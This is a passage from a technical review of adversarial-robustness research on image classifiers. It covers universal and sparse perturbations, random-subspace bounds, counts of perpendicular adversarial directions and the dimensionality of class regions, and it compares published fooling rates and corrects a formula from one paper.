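Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, also limit how many pixels the perturbation may alter. Their power method works like the one for hidden layers, except that each iteration keeps only the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The number of entries kept shrinks gradually to the target. They used 256 ImageNet images, altered 5% of the pixels and let each altered pixel change by up to the full pixel range. The fooling rate was 94.8% on ResNet-152, 52.5% on a vision transformer (ViT) and 15.2% on EfficientNet-B3.

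The original singular-vector attack, limited to 10/255 per pixel value, reached 35.9%, 26.0% and 13.5% on the same three networks. The comparison is uneven because, before any clipping to valid pixel values, the sparse perturbation is 3.3 times as long as the dense one if each altered pixel changes in one colour channel, and 5.7 times as long if it changes in all three. The sparse perturbation's length is therefore roughly 13,000 to 22,000 on the 0–255 scale. Even random perturbations start to fool CaffeNet on a typical image at a length of about 20,000.

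The sparse attack's advantage over the dense one largely disappears when the perturbations have similar lengths. On ResNet-152, for example, the sparse attack matched the dense one's fooling rate by altering 0.27% of pixels, which makes the two perturbations about equally long. A comparison with randomly placed pixels of the same magnitude would show how much the singular vector contributes, but the baselines are all other optimised attacks.

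| Source | Data and networks | Images used | Budget | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khrulkov and Oseledets | ImageNet: VGG-19, VGG-16, ResNet-50 | 64 | ℓ∞, 10 of 255 | 60%, 52%, 44% |
| Cui and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST: four-layer network; CIFAR-10: VGG-19 | 200 | ℓ2, 10 (pixel scale not stated) | 73.3%, 74.9% |
| Kamath and colleagues, gradient version | ImageNet: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 64 | ℓ2, 7.1% of average image length | 19%, 21%, 16% |
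| Kuvshinova and colleagues | ImageNet: ResNet-152, ViT, EfficientNet-B3 | 256 | 5% of pixels, any size of change | 94.8%, 52.5%, 15.2% |

### Fooling most images with little of the gradient

A perturbation can have a high fooling rate even if its direction captures very little of the boundary normals' squared length. On CaffeNet, as calculated earlier, a perturbation of length 2,000 needs a cosine of only 0.026 with the boundary normal to fool an image at the typical distance from the boundary. A direction with exactly that cosine to every normal would fool every image at that distance, yet capture only 0.07% of the normals' squared length. It would still be about ten times better aligned with the normals than a typical random direction.

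Such a direction can arise when a perturbation pushes images towards one class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbation for GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, moved images from most classes into a few dominant labels. A linear model with C perpendicular weight vectors of equal length is again a useful example. If all the rival classes of an image have the same score, a step along one rival's weight vector needs to be only √2 times as long as the smallest perturbation to move the image into that class. The step works for images of every other class, but its direction captures only 1/C of the squared length of the pooled normals, or 0.1% with 1,000 classes.

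An experiment by Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, also suggests that universal perturbations contain only a small part of what makes individual ones work. They added perturbations aimed at randomly chosen classes to images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, relabelled the images with those classes and trained new networks on them. The networks reached 74.5% accuracy on unaltered test images when each training image had its own perturbation, and 23.2% when the perturbations were universal (chance is 10%). The experiment measures useful signal instead of squared length, so it doesn't give a captured share.

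Curvature is another possible explanation for universal perturbations, besides shared normals. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes theoretical work that attributes them to shared directions along which the decision boundary is highly curved. A perturbation perpendicular to the boundary normal never reaches a flat boundary, but it can reach one that bends towards the image. For CaffeNet's typical distance to the boundary of 52 and a perturbation length of 2,000, a radius of curvature of about 39,000 is small enough. This is a gentle curve compared with the average image's length of about 50,000. A universal perturbation could therefore succeed without aligning closely with the gradients.

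### Several perturbations for one network

Universal perturbations are not unique. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues goes through the sample images one at a time. When the current perturbation fails to change an image's predicted class, the algorithm adds the smallest further perturbation that does, then projects the total back within the norm limit. For GoogLeNet, five random orderings of the images produced five perturbations, with a normalised inner product of at most 0.1 between any two.

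Even a linear classifier, whose gradient matrix has rank one, can have many perpendicular adversarial directions, so five nearly perpendicular solutions don't by themselves imply that the gradients vary. But on a two-class linear model, this algorithm would only add vectors parallel to the weight vector, so under an ℓ2 budget every ordering of the data would give the same direction up to sign. The five solutions differ so much that the boundary normals the algorithm followed must have pointed in several directions.

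Retraining gives further evidence that no single direction is essential. The same researchers trained VGG-F, a small ImageNet network, for five more epochs with a pool of ten universal perturbations added to about half of the training images. A newly computed perturbation then fooled the network on 76.2% of validation images, down from 93.7%. After a second round with a new pool, the rate was 80.0%. The network had become less sensitive to the perturbations in the pools, but the algorithm could still find others.

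### Tests on newer networks

Kuvshinova and colleagues reran the dense singular-vector attack on nine ImageNet networks, using 256 images and searching for the best layer and q separately for each network. It fooled ResNet-101 on 50% of images, the two vision transformers on 26% and 31%, and EfficientNet-B3 on 13%. The method therefore also works on networks not tested in the 2017 paper, but less well on most of them.

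*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tested eight ImageNet models, most of them ResNet-50s trained without labels, against a set of universal attacks that included the singular-vector attack. Averaged over these attacks, accuracy fell by 38% for the most robust model and by 50% for the ordinary supervised one. These averages don't show the effect of the singular-vector attack alone.

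Evidence on current transformers comes mainly from other methods. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) trained a single perturbation that disrupted several transformer-based models of tissue images, while random noise of the same magnitude had a negligible effect. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limitations on vision transformers. No 2025 or 2026 replication of the active-subspace attack or of the method of Kamath and colleagues on current models appears to have been published.

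Recent measurements also cast doubt on the linear approximation behind all these methods. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak et al., November 2026) compared the actual responses of seven image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, with the Jacobian's predictions. For every encoder, the response along the leading singular direction differed from the prediction by more than 10% on at least 90% of images before the perturbation reached 0.1 gray levels per pixel value. Beyond that point, the outputs changed less than predicted.

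The singular-vector attack changes every pixel value by 10 gray levels, at least 100 times as much. Szymkowiak and colleagues computed a separate direction for each image from the encoder's final output, whereas the attack uses early layers, which may stay linear over larger perturbations. If they do not, the attack's success depends mostly on how the network behaves far from the original images and is weak evidence about the gradients at those images.

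## Perturbations confined to random subspaces

A random subspace also contains a fairly small adversarial perturbation for almost every image, provided that the attacker may use a different one for each image. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calculates the size of these perturbations. The result holds whether or not the gradients at different images have anything in common, so it gives a baseline for every attack that searches a small subspace.

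### Derivation for a flat boundary

Let S be a random subspace with m of the d input dimensions, and let r_S be the length of the smallest perturbation inside S that changes the predicted class. Take the linear classifier f(x) = w · x − b again, with an image at f(x) > 0, and write Pw for the projection of w onto S. A perturbation r inside S changes f by w · r = Pw · r, because the rest of w is perpendicular to S. The best direction is therefore −Pw, and

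r_S = f(x)/‖Pw‖, compared with r* = f(x)/‖w‖ for an unrestricted attack.

The ratio r_S/r* is ‖w‖/‖Pw‖, so it depends only on how much of w lies inside S. To find this, rotate the whole space until S consists of the first m coordinate axes. Since S was random, w/‖w‖ is now a random unit vector. Its d squared coordinates sum to one and by symmetry average 1/d each, so the first m sum to m/d on average. S thus captures about m/d of the squared length of w, and

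r_S ≈ √(d/m) · r*.

For ImageNet inputs, with d = 150,528, a perturbation confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions (m = 1,505) must be 10 times as long as an unrestricted one. With m = 10 the factor is about 123, and with a single random direction it is 388. On CaffeNet, where r* is typically about 52 and the average image has a length of about 50,000, these perturbations are about 1%, 13% and 40% as long as the average image.

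The captured share varies from draw to draw, but only slightly when m is large. Fawzi and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on r_S that hold with a chosen probability. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes and m = 1,505, their formula puts the factor between 9.2 and 10.9 with at least 90% probability. For m = 10, the range is 55 to 545, so the figure of 123 is only a typical value.

The case m = 1, a single random direction, was studied earlier. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compares random noise with the smallest adversarial perturbation for linear classifiers. In an example with 2,500 dimensions, random noise had to be at least 15 times as long as the adversarial perturbation to change the predicted class in 1% of draws. The typical factor would be around √2,500 = 50, but an occasional draw aligns better with the weight vector w.

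### The curvature condition

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, and a perturbation inside S runs almost parallel to it for a long distance. For m = d/100, the perturbation has a length of about 10r*, but its component perpendicular to the boundary is only r*. If the boundary bends away from the image over that distance, the perturbation may not reach it.

Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it, and do the same for the other side. The curvature κ is the reciprocal of the smallest such radius anywhere on that boundary. Their theorem requires

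κ · r* ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d),

where ζ is a factor that approaches 1 as m grows. With more than two classes, the condition applies to the boundary with each rival class that is close enough to matter, with r* replaced by the distance to that boundary. The points where several boundaries meet, which can be infinitely sharp, don't count. Under this condition r_S stays between about 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m) · r*, apart from the variation between draws.

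The condition takes this form because a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent plane by about L²/(2R) over a sideways distance L. With L = √(d/m) · r*, the departure is about r*²d/(2mR), which is much smaller than r* only if r*/R is much smaller than 2m/d.

The condition can fail when the adversarial region is a ball and the image lies outside it. Suppose S captures exactly 1% of the squared length of the gradient. If the ball's radius is 1,000r*, the smallest successful perturbation in S has length 10.6r*, close to the 10r* for a flat boundary. If the radius is below about 200r*, S contains no adversarial perturbation of any length, because every line through the image within S misses the ball.

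The condition is very strict for small m. With 1,000 classes, m = 1,505 and a probability of 90%, the radius has to be about 600r*, or 31,000 for CaffeNet's typical boundary distance, which is comparable to the length of an image. For m = 10 it would have to be about 1.7 million r*, so the boundary would have to be practically flat. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect the factor of 123 on a real network, and whether it holds has to be measured.

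Real boundaries probably don't meet the condition everywhere, but a random subspace mostly avoids the directions in which they curve. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, computed the curvature of two CIFAR-10 networks' boundaries near 1,000 images and found it close to zero in the large majority of directions and substantial in a few. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured a ResNet-50's boundary curvature near 50 CIFAR-10 images and found much less of it within random subspaces than within subspaces spanned by adversarial perturbations. A smaller test on a WideResNet-70 gave largely the same result.

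Both definitions of curvature assume a smooth boundary, but networks with ReLU units have boundaries made of flat pieces with kinks. Paiton and colleagues got around this by training networks with smooth units. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a condition that kinks don't violate. It requires only that, within some distance of the image, the boundary lies between two planes parallel to the tangent plane and close to it.

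### The test on four networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on LeNet, trained once on MNIST and once on CIFAR-10, and on VGG-F and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. They drew a new random subspace for each of 1,000 images and searched it for the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted class. They then divided the length of this perturbation by √(d/m) times the length of the smallest unrestricted perturbation. The averages below would be 1 if the formula were exact. The last column also gives the standard deviation over images.

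| Network | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/36 | m = d/64 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

All the averages lie between 1.00 and 1.10. The large spread on MNIST is mostly chance. There d/100 is only about 8 dimensions, so even with a flat boundary the random draw of S would give a standard deviation of about 0.33. On ImageNet the draw would give a standard deviation of only 0.02 and raise the average above 1 by less than 0.001. The measured excess of 4% must therefore have another cause, such as slight curvature or a search that doesn't quite find the smallest perturbation.

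The measurements stop at 1% of the dimensions. For m = 10, the paper shows only one VGG-F example, in which the perturbation is visibly fainter than random noise with the same effect. Another example uses a subspace that isn't quite random, spanned by copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. It has d/m = 228, so the formula predicts a factor of about 15. The best combination of these words changed the network's prediction to "pineapple" without visibly changing the image.

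### Success rates at a fixed budget

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how often an attack with a fixed budget succeeds when it is confined to a random subspace. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image they drew a new subspace V, usually by letting the attack change only dim V of the dim X pixel values, chosen at random. They then ran PGD inside V for 16 steps and recorded the share of images that the network misclassified, for many combinations of budget and dimension. This share includes images that the network misclassifies without an attack, so the ImageNet curves start at about 27% instead of zero.

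When the attack's success rate is plotted against the budget ε, each subspace dimension gives its own curve, and the curves for smaller dimensions lie further to the right. The curves nearly coincide when plotted against ε · √(dim V/dim X) for an ℓ2 budget, or ε · (dim V/dim X) for an ℓ∞ budget. The √(d/m) formula predicts the ℓ2 result, because if every image's smallest perturbation grows by the same factor, the whole success curve stretches horizontally by that factor.

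Godfrey and colleagues also report that attack success falls substantially only when the attacker controls less than about 10% of the dimensions. This threshold depends on the perturbation budget. Under their scaling, doubling an ℓ∞ budget halves the fraction of dimensions needed for the same success rate, and doubling an ℓ2 budget cuts it to a quarter.

The exponent comes from the dual norm. For a linear classifier, the largest change in w · δ under the constraint ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε is ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the attacker may change only m randomly chosen entries, the norm runs over only those entries of w:

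(Σ |wᵢ|^q)^(1/q), summed over the m allowed entries.

The sum has m terms instead of d, so it shrinks to about m/d of its full value, and the norm shrinks by a factor of (m/d)^(1/q). This factor is √(m/d) for ℓ2, where q = 2, and m/d for ℓ∞, where q = 1. Under ℓ∞, each pixel value adds |wᵢ| to the total, so an attacker who can change only 1% of the pixel values has about 1% of the full effect.

For p = 1, q is infinite and the exponent 1/q is zero, so the formula says that the dimension doesn't matter at all. An ℓ1 budget limits the total change, and the best use of it is to put everything on the one pixel value with the largest |wᵢ|. The attacker's success then depends on the largest entry among the m available, which is usually smaller than the largest of all d. Godfrey and colleagues estimate the difference by assuming that the entries of w follow a normal distribution. The required increase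 in budget for ImageNet-sized inputs is then very different for the three norms:

| Dimensions the attacker controls | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1, normal entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,505 | 100 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 15,053 | 123 | 2.7 |

The ℓ1 estimate fits the measurements only roughly. On MNIST, it aligned the curves for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected those for low to medium dimensions. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attack success fell at the largest budgets. This suggests that PGD was not finding the best perturbations, because a larger budget can never make the best attack worse. A version of PGD that changed only the most sensitive pixel value at each step failed on ImageNet, possibly because 16 steps can change at most 16 of the 150,528 values.

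The ℓ∞ exponent also depends on V being spanned by pixel axes. The derivation assumes that V has the same ℓp geometry as an ordinary m-dimensional space, but for a subspace at a random angle to the pixel axes, this is true only for ℓ2. The difference is large at m = 1, where changing one randomly chosen pixel value typically requires on the order of d times the smallest ℓ∞ budget. For noise spread over all pixel values, Franceschi and colleagues show that the factor is of order √d for a typical linear classifier. Godfrey and colleagues tested subspaces at random angles only on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget, where the curves again coincided after the √(dim V/dim X) rescaling.

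### Why these results say nothing about shared directions

The derivation of the √(d/m) formula involves one image and one gradient. The average captured share is m/d for every gradient, so it is also m/d across any collection of gradients, whether they are all identical or all perpendicular.

The linear classifier has an effective rank of 1, while the ball has an effective rank of d if the images are evenly scattered. If the ball is large enough to meet the curvature condition, the smallest perturbation in a random subspace is about √(d/m) times r* for both, so an experimenter who measured only r_S/r* couldn't tell them apart.

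Using the same random subspace for every image barely changes this. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that a random k-dimensional subspace has a cosine of at least √(k/d) − t with the gradient, except with probability at most 2exp(−t²d/2). They make no assumption about how gradients at different images relate. For ImageNet with k = 1,505 and t = 0.01, a single subspace is expected to have a cosine of at least 0.09 with the gradients at 99.9% of images. Such a subspace is viable for an attack in their sense, although it is chosen without using the model. They also ran single-step attacks in random subspaces on the networks from their eigenvalue histograms, including the one with random weights. The fooling rates met the theoretical lower bounds in every case, so success in a random subspace doesn't depend on training.

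There is one trace of shared directions that a random-subspace experiment could detect. If a single subspace serves all images, the average captured share varies from draw to draw, and it varies more when the gradients are aligned, because they all gain or lose together. For m and an effective rank that are both much smaller than d, the standard deviation is a fraction of about

√(2/(m × effective rank))

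of the mean. With m = 10, that is 45% for an effective rank of 1 and 4.5% for an effective rank of 100. But both Fawzi and colleagues and Godfrey and colleagues drew a new subspace for every image, which averages this signal away.

An attack's success in a small subspace is therefore weak evidence of low-rank gradients unless the attack does clearly better there than in a random subspace of the same dimension. The CaffeNet test with the top 100 singular vectors was informative because the researchers added the same random vector from their span to every image. If they had instead searched the span for the best perturbation at each image, success on half of the images would have been weak evidence. This is because, by the √(d/m) formula, the smallest successful perturbation in a random 100-dimensional subspace has a length of about 2,000 at a typical image, which is the length they used.

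Some later work uses random or otherwise fixed subspaces for comparison. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) measures the distance to the decision boundary in a sequence of chosen subspaces and compares the distances to find which directions the network uses. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) computes a subspace from the network's weights at each image and removes the part of an adversarial perturbation that lies in it. This cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. The computed subspace matters to the attack, but it depends on the image, so the result doesn't show that different images share it.

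The 2017 paper by Fawzi and colleagues comes closer to testing whether adversarial perturbations at different images share directions. From 100 CIFAR-10 training images, they computed the directions in which the boundary curves most and combined them into one 200-dimensional subspace. A random vector's projection onto this subspace is 0.25 times as long as the vector, as expected from √(200/3,072). For adversarial perturbations, the ratio was 0.64 on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN, another small convolutional network. The subspace contains about 41% and 36% of their squared length, respectively, compared with 6.5% for a random subspace of the same size. To first order, an attack confined to the shared subspace would need a perturbation about 1.6 times as long as r*, compared with 3.9 times for the random subspace. The perturbations at different images therefore share directions on these two networks,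 although more than half of their squared length lies outside the 200 dimensions.

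## Counting adversarial directions and the size of class regions

Tramèr and colleagues counted mutually perpendicular adversarial directions at single images and found about 25, a figure often quoted as the dimension of the space of adversarial examples. The count depends mainly on how large a perturbation the attacker may use, and it doesn't measure how many directions gradients share across images. The regions that networks assign to a class have much higher dimensions, often in the thousands. Both findings are compatible with gradients that all point the same way.

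### The gradient-aligned method

Tramèr and colleagues looked for as many perpendicular perturbations r₁, …, r_k as possible, each no longer than ε and each able to fool the network alone. Suppose the loss has to rise by γ before the predicted class changes. To first order, each perturbation must then satisfy

rᵢ · g ≥ γ,

where g is the input gradient at the image. A perturbation of the full length ε does so if its cosine with g is at least

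α = γ / (ε‖g‖).

By the earlier lemma, at most min(⌊1/α²⌋, d) mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with g, because their squared cosines sum to at most one by Pythagoras' theorem.

To reach the bound, let k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d), and let z be the unit vector whose first k entries are 1/√k and whose other entries are zero. Each of the first k coordinate axes has a cosine of 1/√k with z, which is at least α. Rotating the space so that z points along g turns these axes into k perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 1/√k to g.

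The paper gives α = ε‖g‖/γ, which is the reciprocal of the correct value. This exceeds 1 whenever the gradient step overshoots the boundary, but the lemma requires α to lie between 0 and 1. The paper's verbal summary repeats the error, with the count rising with γ and falling with ε. With the correct α, the count is about (ε‖g‖/γ)², which rises with ε and falls with γ.

If the loss rises at the constant rate ‖g‖ along the gradient, the boundary lies at distance r* = γ/‖g‖, and the count becomes (ε/r*)², as for the linear classifier described earlier. If ε is five times r*, the count is 25 directions.

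In practice, the attacker doesn't know the right γ, and the boundary isn't flat. Tramèr and colleagues therefore repeated the construction for several values of γ, tested every resulting perturbation on the network and kept the value for which the most perturbations caused misclassification. They counted only those perturbations.

The 2017 paper left the ℓ∞ case open, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) solved it for directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. The same limit holds, with the gradient's sign replacing the gradient. For example, dividing the pixel values at random into four equal groups gives four directions, each of which opposes the gradient's sign on one group and follows it on the other three. Any two directions agree on half of the pixel values and disagree on the rest, so they are perpendicular. On average, each raises the loss half as much as the full sign step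 does.

Similar sets exist for 16, 36, 64 and 100 directions. In a set of 16, each direction agrees with the gradient's sign on 62.5% of the pixel values. Ilyas and colleagues tested partly random signs and found that 60% agreement was enough to fool an ImageNet network on most images, so most of the images tested probably had around 16 perpendicular adversarial directions within the budget.

### Counts on MNIST

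Tramèr and colleagues applied the ℓ2 method to MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 5. They computed the directions on a source network and tested them on a target network with a different architecture. The counts are averages over images.

| Networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random points in the span that fool the source | Random points in the span that fool the target |
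|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

On the fully connected source network, the most vulnerable images had more than 200 directions.

Random points in the span may succeed so often because of how they were drawn. If the boundary is flat, at most half of the vectors drawn evenly from the span could succeed, because the other half point away from it. Tramèr and colleagues do not specify how they drew the points, and they may have combined the directions with positive weights only. A typical combination of 44 directions with positive weights has a cosine of about 0.8 with the gradient, compared with 0.15 for each direction alone. If the points were drawn this way, the high success rates mainly show that a step roughly along the gradient works, not that almost the whole span is adversarial.

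The count also depends on how the search divides the gradient. A search that always takes the best remaining direction starts close to the gradient, and directions perpendicular to the gradient do not increase the loss to first order. Tramèr and colleagues tried such a search on a fully connected network, using a second-order approximation of the loss, and found an average of 1.00 directions per image. A method using convex optimisation within the region around the image where the network is exactly linear found 2.58. The gradient-aligned method finds many more because it gives each direction an equal, small share of the gradient.

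They used a similar idea on DREBIN, a malware dataset that they reduced to 1,000 yes-or-no features per app. They divided the most influential features into non-overlapping groups of at most ten, so changes to different groups are perpendicular. On average, they found 42 groups for which changing any one group was enough to fool a neural network, and 22 of those also worked on a second network. Flipping ten random features did not raise the error rate.

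### Why the count exceeds the formula

The formula predicts far fewer than 44 directions. On a similar fully connected network, Tramèr and colleagues measured a mean distance of 1.64 to the boundary along the gradient, which gives a prediction of (5/1.64)², or about 9.

Averaging explains part of the gap. The count grows with 1/r*², so a few images very close to the boundary can raise the mean a lot. An image with r* = 0.35, for instance, has about 200 directions. Averaging alone would raise the mean from 9 to 44 only if a typical image's boundary distance were a factor of two above or below the median, assuming a log-normal distribution. The nearest boundary point may also be closer than the one along the gradient, which would raise the predicted count.

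The experiment also departs from the lemma's conditions. Before testing a perturbed image, Tramèr and colleagues clipped its pixel values to the range 0 to 1. Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of perturbations was exactly perpendicular after clipping. They conclude that the reported dimensions rest on ill-defined subspaces.

The effect can be large on MNIST because most pixels are black, and clipping removes every negative change to a black pixel. Two perpendicular perturbations with normally distributed entries would be only about 71 degrees apart after clipping on an all-black image. If the perturbations aren't perpendicular, the lemma doesn't limit how many there can be, since any number of vectors can have the same cosine with g. Clipping may therefore have inflated the counts, although the clipped perturbations could still span as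 many dimensions as the originals.

Paiton and colleagues avoided clipping by building the pixel range into their search. The search finds the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. On a ResNet-50 trained normally on CIFAR-10, they stopped the search after it had found 50 directions for each of 100 images. At a length of 0.25, the first direction fooled the network on 98% of the images and the tenth on 89%. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of images, probably because MNIST pixel values lie close to the limits of the allowed range.

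We can learn more about the network from these counts than from the gradient-aligned ones. With a single flat boundary, the search would find the normal in its first step and nothing afterwards, however large the budget. A linear model with ten classes has nine boundaries around each image and so allows at most nine directions. The search found 50 for the CIFAR-10 network, so that network is clearly nonlinear within a short distance of each image. But the search ran separately at every image, so it does not show whether the 50 directions at one image have anything in common with those at another.

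### The figure of 25 dimensions

The "about 25" in the abstract of Tramèr and colleagues is the 24.87 directions that transferred between two fully connected MNIST networks. Convolutional networks gave 2.24 under the same budget. To first order, halving the budget would also cut the number of directions on the source network to a quarter. (That a budget of exactly five times r* would give 25 is a coincidence.)

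The figure is still cited as a general constant. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, cite it without specifying the dataset, model or perturbation budget. They use it to argue that testing a model against every attack that might transfer to it is infeasible. They also repeat the explanation that attacks transfer because larger adversarial subspaces are more likely to intersect.

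Dimension alone does not explain transfer well. Two linear subspaces in general position share a line or more only if their dimensions sum to more than the dimension of the input space. Two random 25-dimensional subspaces of MNIST's 784-dimensional input space therefore meet only at the origin. If directions computed for an image on one network also fool another, the likelier reason is that the two networks have similar gradients at that image.

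The count is also unrelated to the effective rank of gradients across images. The construction fixes only the angle between each direction and the gradient at one image, and the experimenter chooses the rotation that determines everything else. Even if the model is linear, the same method can return a set of directions at another image whose span overlaps the first set's span only along the gradient.

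Pooling these directions would give a misleading spectrum. For example, with a linear classifier on 784 pixels and a budget of five times r*, one could collect one successful perturbation per image, each with a cosine of 0.2 with the correct direction and otherwise random. The collection would have an effective rank of about 360, although all the gradients lie on a single line. As Dohmatob and colleagues point out, an attacker who searched only along that line would do just as well. A matrix of perturbations therefore gives information about the rank of the gradients only if the perturbations are close to the smallest possible.

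The count measures slack in the budget, meaning the number of perpendicular directions an attacker could choose from at one image. This slack makes inaccurate gradient estimates good enough, which affects how many queries an attack needs. The effect depends on ε/r*, not on any shared structure.

### Regions of confident classification

Fort and colleagues estimate the dimension of the whole region of inputs that a network assigns to a class. They search for an input of that class in random slices of the d-dimensional input space and find the smallest slice dimension m at which the search reliably succeeds. The region's dimension is then about d − m, by the same rule about when flat subspaces meet. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, all ten classes had regions of more than 3,000 dimensions out of 3,072. Training on more images or using wider networks raised the dimension, while averaging the predictions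 of several networks lowered it.

Salvatore and colleagues sampled the regions instead. To draw a sample, they started from an image of uniform random noise and repeated two steps:

1. Move the image along the gradient of the class's log-probability.
2. Clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

They stopped as soon as the confidence passed 90%, and collected up to a million samples per class.

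They estimated the dimension in two ways. One is the participation ratio, with the samples' mean subtracted. The other uses only the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the samples lie on a surface of dimension m, the share of samples for which the ratio of these two distances exceeds μ is

μ^(−m),

so a line fitted on logarithmic axes gives m. In 20 dimensions, the median ratio is 1.035, and in 500 dimensions it is only 1.0014. The nearest-neighbour method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with m. With fewer, it underestimates, so its values for networks are lower bounds.

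A related measure is local intrinsic dimensionality. If the number of neighbours within a radius r of a point grows as r^m, its value at that point is m. Ma, Li and colleagues used it to distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary ones in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). The measure describes how a set of points spreads out around an image, so it too doesn't show whether gradients at different images align.

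For the class regions of a standard CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet, Salvatore and colleagues found a nearest-neighbour dimension of at least 500 and a participation ratio of about 3,060. The values for natural images of a class were only about 10 and 20, respectively. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 gave a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP's regions were similarly large, even for a prompt of random letters.

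The participation ratio near 3,060 partly reflects the sampling. A million images of the starting noise would have a ratio of about 3,063 without any gradient ascent. If the ascent hardly moves the noise, the samples keep its even spread in all directions. The ratio is then less informative about the region's shape, but the small movement shows that the region comes very close to almost every noise image.

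### Robust networks and the toy ellipsoid

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region that fills nearly all of input space is near every image, including images of other classes, and that adversarial examples originate from this closeness. They predicted that networks with smaller regions would be more robust and tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them adversarially trained.

The participation ratio fell as accuracy under attack rose. In the most robust networks it was about 250, and the nearest-neighbour dimension was about 150. The decline was uneven, and a network with 43% accuracy under attack still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, the ratios for deer, dogs and horses were 80, 133 and 140, and some samples from these regions looked like the animals. In nearly all other cases, the samples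 looked like noise.

The noise had to travel farther to reach lower-dimensional regions. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones, compared with an expected 512 between two random images. Starting from natural images gave slightly smaller distances but nearly the same ordering of networks.

To explain the link, they modelled the region as a solid ellipsoid of dimension m, placed at random in the d-dimensional cube of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

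(d − m)/6 + max(0, √(m/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Two independent random pixel values differ by 1/6 on average when squared. The ellipsoid has no extent in d − m directions, and each of these contributes the full 1/6. In the other m directions, the image lies about √(m/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that distance.

With d = 3,072 and semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives about 11 at full dimension instead, because it approximates the ellipsoid as a sphere, which leaves out the effect of the short axes.

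The model assumes that the region has large semi-axes, and high dimension alone would not bring it close. A ball of radius 0.1 has full dimension, but the formula puts its expected squared distance from a random image at about 507. The correlation across the 18 networks is also weaker support than it looks, because both measurements use the same samples, and noise can lose its high participation ratio when it has to move far rather than barely at all. The results still show that robust networks have regions further from noise and from natural images, but they don't show that lower dimension makes the networks robust.

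Fort and colleagues found that networks more robust to random noise and common image corruptions had higher-dimensional class regions, the opposite of the relation for worst-case perturbations. Both results can be true, because these are different kinds of robustness and the methods measure different things. A slice counts as a success if it meets the region at any distance, while the participation ratio depends on how evenly the samples are spread.

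### Full-dimensional regions with a single normal

These dimensions are all consistent with low-rank gradients. Even a linear two-class model has full-dimensional class regions, though its input gradients all lie along the normal to its decision boundary. In the sampling procedure of Salvatore and colleagues, noise samples on the wrong side of that boundary would move straight along the normal and keep their spread in the other 3,071 directions. With a million samples, the participation ratio would be about 3,062, almost the same as for the WideResNet.

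A region whose samples have a low participation ratio can have boundary normals in very many directions. For example, a region shaped like a long tube with a round cross-section might extend 100 times as far in ten directions as in the other 3,062. Its samples would have a participation ratio of about 11, but the normals on its sides would point in all the narrow directions, so their effective rank would be about 3,062.

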